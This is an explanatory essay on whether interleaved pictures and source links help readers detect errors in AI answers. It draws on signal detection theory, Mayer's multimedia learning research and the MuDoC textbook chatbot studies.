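# Whether pictures and source links help people catch errors in AI answers

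## What it means to check an AI answer, and how success is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini increasingly answer typed questions with more than text. An *interleaved answer* has pictures between the paragraphs they belong to. A *source link* opens the document, or the exact passage, cited for a statement. Both can make an answer easier to follow, but that doesn't necessarily mean they help a reader notice that part of it is false, because catching an error is a different task from learning.

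Suppose someone asks how the heart pumps blood. The assistant replies with four short paragraphs, a diagram of the heart cut open, and three source links. Nearly all of the answer is correct. The right side of the heart sends blood to the lungs, the left side sends it to the rest of the body, and valves stop it from flowing backwards. But one sentence is false: "At each beat, small muscles inside the heart pull the valves open." The pressure of the blood pushes the valves open. The small muscles do exist, and thin cords connect them to two of the four valves, but they keep those valves from turning inside out when the heart squeezes.

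The diagram is accurate, but it may still make the false sentence more believable. It shows the muscles with cords running up to the flaps of the valves, which is what a reader would expect to see if the muscles did the pulling. A still picture doesn't show which way the force goes. If the false sentence had been that the left side pumps blood to the lungs, the arrows on the same diagram would have shown the error.

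### Doubting, finding, comparing, deciding

To catch the error in the sentence about the valves, a reader has to doubt the sentence, find relevant evidence, compare the sentence with it, and decide whether to accept or reject the answer. Suppose the first link opens a hospital leaflet on heart attacks, the second a page on the heart's electrical rhythm, and the third a textbook chapter with a paragraph on valves. A reader who opens only the leaflet has tried to check the answer but has learned nothing about valves.

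In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish attempted from successful verification. They also separate both from scepticism, which comes earlier, and from reliance, which is whether the answer affects what the person then does. People may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found an error. Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, only two examined scepticism and six examined verification, while nearly all recorded reliance. So when an interface changes how many wrong answers people accept, it is often unclear which of these steps it affected.

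In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an AI tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Several said they went by instinct and checked when an answer seemed strange. That is a reasonable way to save time, but it works badly for errors that look normal. The valve sentence, for example, would probably not seem strange to someone who had just looked at the diagram.

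What people do is harder to observe than what they report. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The records don't include clicks or outside searches, so this figure leaves out anyone who checked silently. It also doesn't measure whether the checking worked.

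The same conversations suggest why the second step, finding evidence, can be hard. About 31.9% of the answers referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address, though the saved records may not preserve every link that users saw. Readers who have a link still need to compare the source with the answer. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported on an analysis in which one in nine claims in those summaries lacked support in the source cited for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists separately whether relevant cues are accessible and whether the person can notice them. A source link can make the textbook paragraph accessible, but the reader still has to notice that it disagrees with the valve sentence.

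Checking AI answers matters partly because people act on what they read, and errors are not rare. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a European Broadcasting Union project, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 AI answers about the news and found at least one significant issue in almost half and major accuracy problems in a fifth. Those answers date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people received wrong AI advice. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%.

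The other reason is that AI companies train and evaluate their models partly on human ratings of their outputs, so a rater who misses an error can end up rewarding it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that raters working without AI help correctly judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate 75.1% of the time on average. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight of AI in high-risk settings depends on people detecting errors reliably. They propose measuring this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise.

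### Catching more errors without checking better

The method needs two numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that a checker marks as wrong. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that the checker marks as wrong. Many studies report only something like the detection rate. An invented example shows why that is a problem.

Suppose two people, Ben and Carla, check the same 100 AI answers, 30 of which are wrong. That share is realistic for an experiment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) deliberately made about 30% of the answers incorrect when they had people check AI-generated answers against articles about science. Ben and Carla start out equally good, each catching 15 of the 30 wrong answers and mistakenly rejecting 7 of the 70 correct ones. Ben then reads a stern warning about AI mistakes and becomes suspicious of every answer. Carla gets links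 to passages that bear directly on each answer, and she reads them.

| | Wrong answers caught (of 30) | Correct answers rejected (of 70) | Right decisions (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben and Carla at first | 15 (50%) | 7 (10%) | 78 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Ben after the warning | 24 (80%) | 23 (33%) | 71 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Carla with the passages | 24 (80%) | 7 (10%) | 87 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

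Both now catch nine more errors. But Ben also rejects 16 more correct answers, so his total of right decisions drops from 78 to 71. He could have got 70 by accepting every answer without reading it. Carla's total rises to 87.

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Ben and Carla each accepted 15 of the 30 wrong answers at first and 6 afterwards, so an experimenter who tested them only on wrong answers could not tell them apart. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, likewise argue in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people catch. Their remedy is to put true but surprising statements beside the false ones and score both.

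The last two columns of the table separate what changed in Ben from what changed in Carla. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a checker tells wrong answers from correct ones. *Response bias*, written c, is the checker's general readiness to accept or reject answers, whatever their quality. The formulas are:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

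The function z converts a percentage into the point on the horizontal axis of the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve's area to its left. The curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. So z(50%) is 0, because half the area lies to the left of the centre, while z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Carla's sensitivity with the passages is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For Ben after the warning, z(33%) is −0.44, so his sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.44 = 1.28, the same as at the start.

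The formulas assume that each answer leaves the checker with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Correct answers produce a bell curve of impressions, and wrong answers produce another of the same width, further to the right, where impressions are stronger. Sensitivity is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. The checker rejects every answer whose impression is stronger than some cut-off, and c is the distance of that cut-off from the point halfway between the centres. Ben moved his cut-off to the left without changing the curves, while Carla's curves moved apart.

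Her c also fell, from 0.6 to 0.2, even though she rejects no more correct answers than before. Her cut-off stayed the same relative to the correct answers, but the halfway point between the curves moved. So it's risky to interpret c without looking at the two rates.

If a checker catches every error, the detection rate is 100% and its z is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by adding one half to the count and one to the total, as Peh and colleagues recommend, so that 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31. The meaning of c's sign depends on what counts as a hit. In the formulas above, a hit is a caught error, and a positive c means a tendency to accept answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, instead count following correct advice as a hit, so a positive c there means a tendency to reject advice.

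Their results include a real-life example of Ben's behaviour. They analysed ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake headlines, and looked at cases in which a person's own judgment disagreed with the AI's. People rejected the AI's advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but also 66% of the time when it was right. With these two rates, the formula gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4. People were mostly sticking with their first opinion, so the 80% rate alone would overstate how well they checked.

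Attempts to teach people to spot false information can have a similar result. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves, and early evaluations found that they rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the available data in which, with two exceptions, the game made players more sceptical of all news and no better at telling true from false. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, who did get better at telling true from false. But they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, in the same order, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues tested 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them, they found no improvement in telling true from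 false and no clear rise in scepticism.

Bias can also shift while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw an AI's recommendation (right 70% of the time), and some could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and so made a different mix of mistakes. People who used the exploration tool needed about as much evidence as those without AI.

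Ben's new habit can make sense, because the best cut-off depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad and 70 of 100 answers are correct, the formula that Peh and colleagues give implies that a checker should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least 2.3 times (70 divided by 30) as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a correct one. If missing an error is far worse than rejecting a correct answer, the bar should be lower. Ben traded 16 extra false rejections for nine extra catches, which is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, as it surely is for drug doses. But Ben could have made that trade simply by deciding to be stricter. To count as a help with checking, a picture or a link should do for people what the passages did for Carla.

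### Learning, trust, preference and error detection

Studies of AI answers often draw conclusions about checking after measuring something else. In the heart answer example, a researcher could measure at least four things.

*Learning* is what the reader can remember or explain afterwards, say on a quiz the next day. Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning explains why adding pictures to words can improve it. But if a diagram makes the explanation of the valves more memorable, the reader may also remember the false part better, and would still do well on a quiz about the rest of the answer.

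Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate it. Irons and colleagues distinguish it from reliance, the behaviour of accepting or rejecting what the system produces. People can trust one source more but rely more on another. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was always available and they could use it anonymously. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Lowering these students' trust in AI might not change their behaviour at all.

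*Preference* is which version of an answer people like or would choose. Blanchard and colleagues cite a car-shopping experiment in which participants were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when their decisions with it were less accurate. They conclude that neither satisfaction nor confidence is a good enough proxy for appropriate reliance.

*Error detection* is whether the reader marks the valve sentence as wrong and leaves the true sentences unmarked. It is the only one of the four measures that directly tests checking. Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to measure it, which is why many of them plant the errors themselves.

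The remaining questions for the experiments are how pictures and source links affect checking. The heart diagram would help a reader who doubted which side pumps blood to the lungs, but it could also reassure a reader who should have doubts about the valves. A source link can take a doubtful reader to the right paragraph in seconds, but a reader who treats the link itself as proof may never open it.

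## Mayer's theory of multimedia learning and the experiments behind it

Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, became interested in pictures because explanations in words often failed. Mayer (1997), in *Multimedia Learning*, describes a student who knows little about the weather and reads a 600-word explanation of lightning. A few minutes later, the student can't answer questions that require reasoning about it any better than someone who has read nothing. Such students often did much better when the explanation came with pictures. The theory that grew out of this work, the cognitive theory of multimedia learning, is about learning, but it describes how a reader uses a sentence and a diagram in enough detail to suggest how pictures might affect checking for errors too.

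### How a reader makes sense of a captioned diagram

Mayer (2024), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning*, bases the theory on three assumptions:

- People process words and pictures in separate channels, though the channels interact.
- Each channel can handle only a few pieces of information at a time.
- Learning is active. The learner has to select the relevant material, organize it into a coherent structure, and integrate it, which means connecting the words with the pictures and both with what the learner already knows.

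In several experiments, Mayer used a diagram that shows the parts of a bicycle pump when the handle goes up and when it goes down. One caption explains that pulling the handle up lets air pass through the inlet valve into the bottom of the cylinder. The other explains that pushing the handle down closes the inlet valve, so the piston forces the air through the outlet valve and into the hose.

A reader's eyes first take in the whole page. Sensory memory holds this image for a fraction of a second, and only what the reader pays attention to reaches *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold and work on at one time. The reader selects words such as "handle", "piston" and "inlet valve" from the captions, and the matching shapes from the drawing.

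Next the reader organizes the words into a chain of causes. Pulling up the handle raises the piston, which opens the inlet valve and closes the outlet valve, so air enters the cylinder. The reader also organizes the images into a chain, in which the handle's movement causes the piston's, and so on. The reader now has two models of the pump in working memory, one made of words and one of pictures.

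Finally, the reader integrates the two models by matching their parts. They link the word "piston" to the disc that slides inside the cylinder, "the inlet valve opens" to the change in the drawn valve, and the causes described in the words to those shown in the pictures. The reader also connects both models to relevant knowledge from long-term memory, such as what a valve does. If all these steps succeed, the reader can answer a question that the captions didn't cover, such as why a pump might take in no air.

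Readers can match a sentence to the corresponding part of a picture only if both are in working memory at the same time. If the diagram is on another page, they may forget part of the sentence while looking for the diagram.

### Paivio, Baddeley and Sweller

The idea of two channels comes from the psychologist Allan Paivio. In his dual coding theory, people handle words and images in separate mental systems and form links between the two. A reader who matches the word "piston" with the drawing of the piston is making one of those links.

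Alan Baddeley's model of working memory explains why each channel is so limited. The EdTech Books textbook chapter *How can multimedia enhance cognition?* lists the model's parts: a phonological loop, which briefly holds speech sounds; a visuospatial sketchpad, which briefly holds images; and a central executive, which directs attention.

Paivio separates words from pictures, while Baddeley's division is closer to one between sounds and sights, so they classify printed words differently. In the version of Mayer's theory used in *Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, Heiser and Lonn, 2001), readers take in printed words through their eyes, as they do pictures, and then turn the words into sounds. Most AI answers use printed words, which compete with any pictures for the reader's visual attention, at least at first.

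Mayer drew on John Sweller's cognitive load theory, in which different kinds of mental effort compete for the same limited capacity. *Extraneous load* is effort caused by how material is presented, such as hunting for the diagram that a sentence refers to. *Intrinsic load* comes from the complexity of the material. *Germane load* is effort spent on building an understanding of it. Mayer calls the corresponding activities extraneous, essential and generative processing.

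If searching for the diagram uses most of a reader's capacity, little remains for working out how the valves behave. A better layout frees some of that capacity, but the reader may not use it, because in Mayer's account generative processing depends on motivation.

### The experiments on pumps, brakes and generators

Mayer's 1997 article brings together eight experiments that compared an explanation in words alone with the same explanation plus pictures. In three of them, college students listened to a narration about a tire pump or a car's brakes, and some also watched a simple 30-second animation in time with it. They went through the material three times. In the other five, students read texts of 750 to 2,000 words about brakes, pumps or electrical generators, with or without captioned illustrations.

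Researchers in this field test both retention, which is what students remember, and transfer, which is how well they can reason with the explanation. Mayer treats transfer as the better measure of understanding. For one transfer question, students had to suggest why no air comes out when someone works the pump's handle several times. Acceptable answers included a hole in the cylinder or a stuck valve, but not "the pump is broken." A student's score was the total number of acceptable answers.

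Students who had pictures gave between 52% and 110% more acceptable answers than students who had only words, with a median gain of 78%. Psychologists call this the *multimedia effect*, the finding that people often learn more from words with pictures than from words alone. In *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, Mayer (2023) reports a median effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.35 across 13 such comparisons from his laboratory. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. (It is not the d′ of signal detection theory.) If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.35 means the average student with pictures did better than about 91% of students without them.

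The median of 78% is a huge effect for an educational experiment, but it describes the people whom pictures help most. Where the researchers had the data, they counted only students who knew little about the subject and were good at imagining objects in space. In three experiments, on brakes, pumps and generators, they also reported results for students who knew more about machines. The gains were 87%, 69% and 52% for the students who knew little, and 15%, 8% and 11% for those who knew more.

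Mayer's explanation is that knowledgeable students form their own mental images as they read, so the printed picture adds little. Other researchers have reported an *expertise reversal effect*, in which aids that help beginners don't help, or even harm, people who know the subject. These gains are therefore a poor guide to how a picture would affect a doctor reviewing an AI answer about the heart.

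### Four principles that apply to AI answers

Mayer's 15 design principles cover more than adding a picture, and four of them apply directly to answers that combine text, pictures and links. The figures below come from experiments by Mayer and his colleagues.

| Principle | Advice to the designer | Tests in favour | Median effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | Leave out material that doesn't serve the explanation | 18 of 19 | 0.86 |
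| Signaling | Highlight the essential material and how it is organized | 26 of 28 | 0.70 |
| Spatial contiguity | Put printed words near the part of the picture they describe | 9 of 9 | 0.82 |
| Redundancy | Don't add on-screen text to pictures that already have narration | 8 of 12 | 0.10 |

Mayer, Heiser and Lonn tested coherence and redundancy in the same experiment. They showed a 140-second narrated animation on how lightning forms to 78 college students who knew little about meteorology. One group saw only the animation. A second group also saw a short written summary of each sentence as they heard it, a third heard six extra sentences with entertaining but irrelevant facts, and a fourth got both additions. The students then had six minutes to write down how lightning works, for up to eight points, and answered four transfer questions.

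The irrelevant facts lowered transfer scores. Researchers call such additions seductive details because they are interesting but don't help explain anything. Pictures can have the same effect. In two further experiments, Mayer and colleagues added short video clips that were interesting but irrelevant to how lightning forms, and transfer scores fell again, even when the clips came before the lesson and couldn't interrupt it. The researchers think the clips bring the wrong prior knowledge to mind, and students then organize the lesson around it. Someone who has just watched lightning hit a tree may treat what follows as a lesson about damage and pay less attention to the electrical charges in the cloud.

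An AI answer about heart valves that opens with a photograph of a man clutching his chest would carry the same risk. But the risk is probably smaller when people read text at their own speed. According to Mayer, the effect may be strongest when learners can't control the pace and the irrelevant material is very interesting.

In the redundancy experiment, the students who saw the written summaries did worse on both tests, even though the summaries only repeated words they heard, because they had to divide their visual attention between the text and the animation. Across all 12 tests, though, the median effect is close to zero, and Mayer limits the principle to fast-paced lessons. It would apply to a voice assistant that talks over a moving diagram and also prints its words on the screen, but not to an AI answer that someone reads in silence.

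Mayer illustrates signaling with a narrated animation on how an airplane achieves lift. Students did better on the transfer test when the narration began with an outline, had headings, and stressed the key words. Verbal signals like these helped in 15 of 16 tests, with a median effect of 0.69. Visual signals such as arrows, spotlights and pointing worked about as well, helping in 11 of 12 tests with a median effect of 0.71. In an AI answer, a signal could be an arrow on the diagram, or a source link that opens a document with the cited passage highlighted. Signals help a learner because the teacher knows which parts matter. An AI system that has made a mistake may well highlight the wrong thing, and a highlight on a true sentence draws attention away from a false one beside it.

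Spatial contiguity is the principle behind the interleaved answer. Mayer's 1997 article describes three experiments in which students received a 600-word text on lightning and five illustrations. For one group, each illustration stood near the paragraph it belonged to, with captions and labels taken from the text. The other group read the text first, gave it back, and then received the illustrations on a separate page without words. Students with the combined version gave 78%, 81% and 70% more acceptable answers to transfer questions, even though the other group had more time in total.

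The captions in those experiments changed two things at once, by repeating the key steps and by putting words and pictures together. Another experiment better isolated the effect of position. Students watched an animation about lightning with printed words either beside the part they described or at the bottom of the screen, and did better when the words were beside it. So there is decent evidence that a beginner would learn more from a heart diagram next to the paragraph on valves than from the same diagram at the end of the answer.

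### How far the findings extend

All the effect sizes in the table come from Mayer's own laboratory, but he points out that independent meta-analyses, which combine results from many research groups, have found similar effects. These include Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) on irrelevant details, Schneider and colleagues (2018) on signaling, and Schroeder and Cenkci (2018) on placing words near pictures. There is little serious doubt that these effects exist, but there is more disagreement about how large they are outside the usual test conditions.

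*When more isn't better* (2025) describes an attempt to test the principles together. The researchers wrote scripts for three ten-minute videos, on how people perceive colour, depth and sound, before designing the visuals. Each video had a rich version that followed the multimedia principles, a sparse version with bullet points, and a version that showed only a title slide. Sixty-five people each watched one video in each format and then answered ten test questions on each video.

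The average scores were 7.00 with rich visuals, 6.78 with sparse ones and 6.63 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The gap between the best and worst format is about 0.14 standard deviations. A study of this size could easily miss a real effect that small, but it should have detected one near 1.35. People rated the rich videos as more engaging than the title slide (4.95 versus 4.50 on a six-point scale), even though their scores were not significantly higher.

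The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments partly because the participants and topics were different. The researchers did not restrict their analysis to beginners with good spatial skills. Their materials also included definitions that words can convey well, such as that of occlusion, where one object partly hides another. The four or five moving parts of a pump are harder to imagine from a description.

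*When more isn't better* also offers a more troubling explanation. In a 2002 experiment on lightning, Moreno and Mayer made the words-only version by deleting the animation from a lesson that included it. Words written to accompany a picture may be hard to follow without it, in which case the comparison overstates how much the picture helps. A test can also overstate the benefit if it asks for the names of parts, because students who have seen a labelled diagram have an advantage whether or not they understand more.

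Mayer's 2024 review, published before this criticism, describes the method at issue. His laboratory uses "value-added" experiments, which compare a basic lesson with the same lesson plus one feature. This is a good way to find out what a single feature does, and it answers the complaint that researchers have studied the principles one by one, since they did so deliberately. It doesn't settle whether the basic lesson was a fair comparison. A test of AI answers would have the same problem. An answer written to go with a diagram might say "the muscles shown here", and deleting the diagram would not produce the answer the AI would have written without one.

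The experiments also cover a narrow range of subjects and learners. *Domain Structure and Complexity in the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reviews the 223 experimental tests behind the theory and finds that 96% used beginners and 87% used simple content. None dealt with an ill-structured subject, where problems have no agreed method or single right answer. People often ask AI assistants about such subjects, such as whether to sue a landlord or what caused a war.

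Mayer's 2024 review states that every principle has boundary conditions, which depend on the learner, the lesson and the circumstances, and it calls for more studies in schools, online courses and professional training. The 2023 chapter gives many of these conditions. For example, signaling may help most when the material is complex and the learner knows little. The University of Melbourne's online guide, *Multimedia Learning Theory (MLT)*, says that some principles hold up outside the laboratory but that it has been difficult to confirm all of them there. The research seems to show that well-placed, relevant pictures help beginners understand how physical things work, but there is little evidence for broader claims.

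### What the theory predicts about catching errors

Even the strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote accurate explanations and tested how well students had absorbed them. The question about the pump that gives no air comes closest to checking an explanation for errors, since the student has to find a fault. But the fault is in an imaginary pump, and to find it the student relies on the explanation being right.

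If the lesson had contained a false sentence, a student who believed it would have lost points only if a question depended on it, and one who noticed it would have earned nothing extra. These tests don't measure how often students catch errors or how often they wrongly reject true statements, so even a very large multimedia effect could come with better checking, worse checking or no change.

Mayer's theory is more useful here than the experimental results. Integration, one of the processes it describes, involves a kind of comparison, because the reader matches the sentence with the picture and with prior knowledge. None of the processes consists of rejecting a statement, however. We can derive two opposed predictions from this comparison and the idea of limited capacity.

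One possibility is that pictures help people check answers by freeing working memory. The heart answer, for example, includes a false sentence about muscles pulling the valves open. Without a diagram, a reader has to imagine where the muscles, cords and valves are, which may take up most of working memory. With the diagram beside the paragraph, the reader has capacity left to ask whether muscles really do this, or to compare the sentence with the textbook chapter, which would raise sensitivity.

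According to Mayer, people don't automatically use spare mental capacity to think harder. Whether they do depends on what they want. A paid rater told to look for mistakes might use it to check the answer, while someone who just wants to know how the heart works might finish reading sooner.

The opposite prediction is that pictures make a false account easier to believe. The heart diagram shows nearly everything the false sentence mentions, and the reader fills in the direction of the force from the sentence. The words and the picture then form a coherent model of a heart whose muscles pull its valves open. According to the theory, people normally come to understand things this way, and the process works the same whether or not the sentence is true. A reader who takes how well the two fit together as a sign of truth will accept the sentence.

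In signal detection terms, easier integration could shift response bias alone or also lower sensitivity. If pictures make true and false sentences more convincing by the same amount, people will accept more of both, and only response bias will shift. If a picture boosts the false sentence more than the true ones, people will also become worse at telling them apart, which is a drop in sensitivity. The heart diagram might do this because it happens to fit the error so well.

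Whether a picture helps a reader catch an error therefore depends largely on what it shows. If the false sentence had been the one about the left side pumping blood to the lungs, the reader would have failed to match the words with the arrows in the diagram, and might have noticed why. But the reader could still have missed the error, because people who understand a subject often correct a mistake in their heads and read on. For example, in explaining how a reader matches the captions with the pump diagram, Mayer's 1997 article pairs the words "the piston moves up" with an image of the handle moving up inside the cylinder. "Handle" must be a mistake for "piston", but a reader who understands the pump by then can easily supply the right word without noticing the wrong one.

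Mayer defines extraneous processing as processing that doesn't serve the goal of the lesson, so what counts as extraneous also changes when the goal is to check an answer. Someone learning about the heart mostly wastes effort by going back and forth between the answer and a textbook passage that covers the same ground, but someone checking the answer has to make that comparison. A designer who follows the principles faithfully might therefore remove the source passage as clutter, which would make the answer easier to learn from but harder to check.

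An experimenter could test which prediction is right by planting errors in AI answers and showing each answer with and without a diagram. The informative errors would be those that the diagram does not contradict, like the one about the valves, because readers could catch the others just by looking at the diagram. With the diagram present, readers should catch more of these informative errors if they use their spare capacity for scrutiny, and fewer if easy integration has the stronger effect.

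## A tutoring chatbot that puts textbook figures and source links in its answers

MuDoC is a chatbot that answers questions about a textbook with text, figures from the book and links to the passages it used. Researchers at Georgia Tech built it, partly on Mayer's principles, and have twice compared it with a text-only version. In the first study, students trusted MuDoC more but solved problems no better with it. In the second, people who used MuDoC scored higher on a test. Both studies are about learning, but they are among the few experiments on AI answers with both pictures and source links.

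### How MuDoC answers a question

In *MuDoC*, Taneja and Goel (2025) describe the first version of the system. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) describe the second, which they tested on 447 pages of a biology textbook.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the textbook's pages into blocks of text and figures. It joins the text blocks into overlapping chunks of at least 8,000 characters. A small language model then summarizes each chunk and writes a caption and description for each figure. Other models convert the chunks and figures into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for items with similar meanings.

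Suppose a student asks about the difference between the two divisions of meiosis, the process that produces egg and sperm cells. GPT-4.1, the language model that writes the answers, can either search the textbook or reply with a clarifying question. A search returns up to ten chunks of text and five figures, which the software ranks by meaning and keywords. The model can then search again or write its answer.

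As it writes, the model marks where each figure should go and cites a block of the textbook for its claims. The software replaces the marks with figures clipped from the book and the citations with link icons. Clicking an icon opens the right page and highlights the passage for several seconds. Each figure has an icon too.

In the first version, after the model had written an answer, the software searched the textbook for the passage most similar to each paragraph and linked to it. That passage discussed something similar but wasn't necessarily where the model had found its claim. Some links led only to a heading. Taneja and colleagues found the newer method more reliable, though it still depends on the model citing the right block.

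Under the instructions based on Mayer's theory, the model should choose explanatory pictures over decorative ones, put each picture near the relevant text, and use pictures that complement the text rather than repeat it. But repetition can be useful to someone checking the answer.

Suppose MuDoC writes that the first division of meiosis separates the two copies of each chromosome. This is false because the first division separates the matching chromosomes that came from the two parents, and the second separates the copies. A figure of the first division would expose the error because it covers the same point as the sentence, but a figure about something else would only add information.

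### The 2025 study

*Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2025) compared the first version of MuDoC with a text-only chatbot called TexDoC. The participants were 30 graduate students at Georgia Tech who had taken a course in AI or machine learning, but not the one whose textbook the chatbots used. Using pen and paper, each student had 20 minutes to solve one problem with TexDoC's help and 20 minutes to solve another with MuDoC's. The researchers varied which problem came first, but TexDoC always came before MuDoC.

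Afterwards, 20 of the 30 students rated MuDoC as more trustworthy and reliable, while 3 favoured TexDoC, and 23 felt more confident about solving problems with MuDoC. But the solutions they wrote with MuDoC scored 0.35 points lower on a 12-point scale, after adjusting for the difficulty of the problems. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .52, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 0.7, so a modest benefit is still possible.

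The researchers had all students use TexDoC first because, in pilot sessions, people who started with MuDoC then tried to recreate its features in TexDoC by typing special requests. But the fixed order makes the results harder to interpret. By the time students reached MuDoC, they had practised on one problem, which could have raised their scores, and had been working for more than half an hour, which could have lowered them.

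It is also unclear how much the pictures contributed to trust, because this version of TexDoC lacked source navigation as well as figures. MuDoC users could click on a paragraph or figure to find it in the textbook, which was open beside the chat. TexDoC users had the textbook in a separate browser tab and had to find the passage themselves. MuDoC also had buttons for summarizing and simplifying text. When students explained why they trusted MuDoC more, they most often cited being able to navigate to the sources.

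Their trust may have been justified. Several students said the links let them check for hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. One said MuDoC "made me think more about the answer and check if it was true." This is only a report of an intention to check, and the study didn't measure how many errors the students found.

Students who had used MuDoC for the easier problem rated it significantly better for confidence than those who had used it for the harder one. Some of what they credited to the chatbot may have come from having an easier problem.

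### The 2026 trial

The second study had a better design. Taneja and colleagues recruited people with a biology major through an online platform and randomly assigned each to one of three systems. TexDoC now had the same kind of source links as MuDoC. The third group used DocSearch, a search tool that highlights relevant passages and figures in the textbook but doesn't write answers.

Everyone took a ten-question test on cell division, watched a 15-minute video about meiosis, and spent 15 to 25 minutes studying with their system. They then took a second ten-question test, on meiosis. The table gives the averages for the 124 people in the analysis.

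| System | People | First test (of 10) | Second test (of 10) | Questions or searches | Edits to notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuDoC (chatbot with figures) | 42 | 6.92 | 7.24 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| TexDoC (text-only chatbot) | 41 | 6.91 | 6.55 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| DocSearch (textbook search) | 41 | 6.98 | 6.77 | 5.3 | 11.4 |

Only the difference between MuDoC and TexDoC was statistically significant (p = .010). MuDoC's lead over DocSearch could easily be due to chance (p = .11), as could DocSearch's small lead over TexDoC. So the trial provides decent evidence that adding figures to this chatbot's answers improved test scores, but not that the chatbot with figures was better than a textbook with a good search function.

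The gap between the two chatbots is 0.69 of a question, or about 0.6 standard deviations. That is a respectable effect, though less than half the median of 1.35 from Mayer's laboratory. A smaller effect makes sense because the people using TexDoC weren't limited to words; they had watched the video and could look at the figures in the textbook.

The researchers excluded 38 of the 162 people who completed the study, including 18 who had done too little during the learning session. Removing inattentive people is common in online studies, but doing so after random assignment could make the groups less comparable if one system bored people more than another.

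The most interesting result for checking is that people using MuDoC clicked through to the textbook less often than people using TexDoC (d = −0.38, p = .08). This was despite MuDoC's figures having their own link icons, which gave its users more opportunities to click. The result is only suggestive, since it misses the usual .05 threshold and clicking was one of several behaviours that the researchers compared.

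Perhaps the pictures drew attention away from the sources. When the researchers asked about the best part of each system, 14 TexDoC users mentioned its transparency, such as the links to the textbook. MuDoC users more often praised the pictures and simplified explanations, although their text had the same kind of links.

But TexDoC users may also have clicked more because they wanted to see diagrams. Nine of them complained about the lack of visual aids, and some disliked switching between tabs to find them. People can open the book to see a diagram without checking a claim, so fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. However, users who open the book less often have fewer chances to notice by accident that it contradicts the answer.

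The trial didn't show whether pictures increase trust when both chatbots have links, because none of its seven rating questions was about trust. Topics included ease of use, clarity and helpfulness, and MuDoC and TexDoC did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions.

### Was cognitive load the reason?

Taneja and colleagues explain the scores with cognitive load theory. They argue that a chatbot reduces extraneous load because people don't have to search for scattered information and piece it together. Pictures increase germane load because people connect what they see with what they read. On this account, TexDoC was easy to use but produced too little germane load, DocSearch offered pictures but took a lot of work to use, and MuDoC was easy to use and offered pictures.

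The explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure cognitive load. Without measurements, the explanation could fit almost any ranking of the three systems. For example, DocSearch users did about as well as TexDoC users despite having a less convenient tool, and the researchers suggest that taking more notes increased their germane load. If DocSearch users had done worse, the researchers could have blamed extraneous load.

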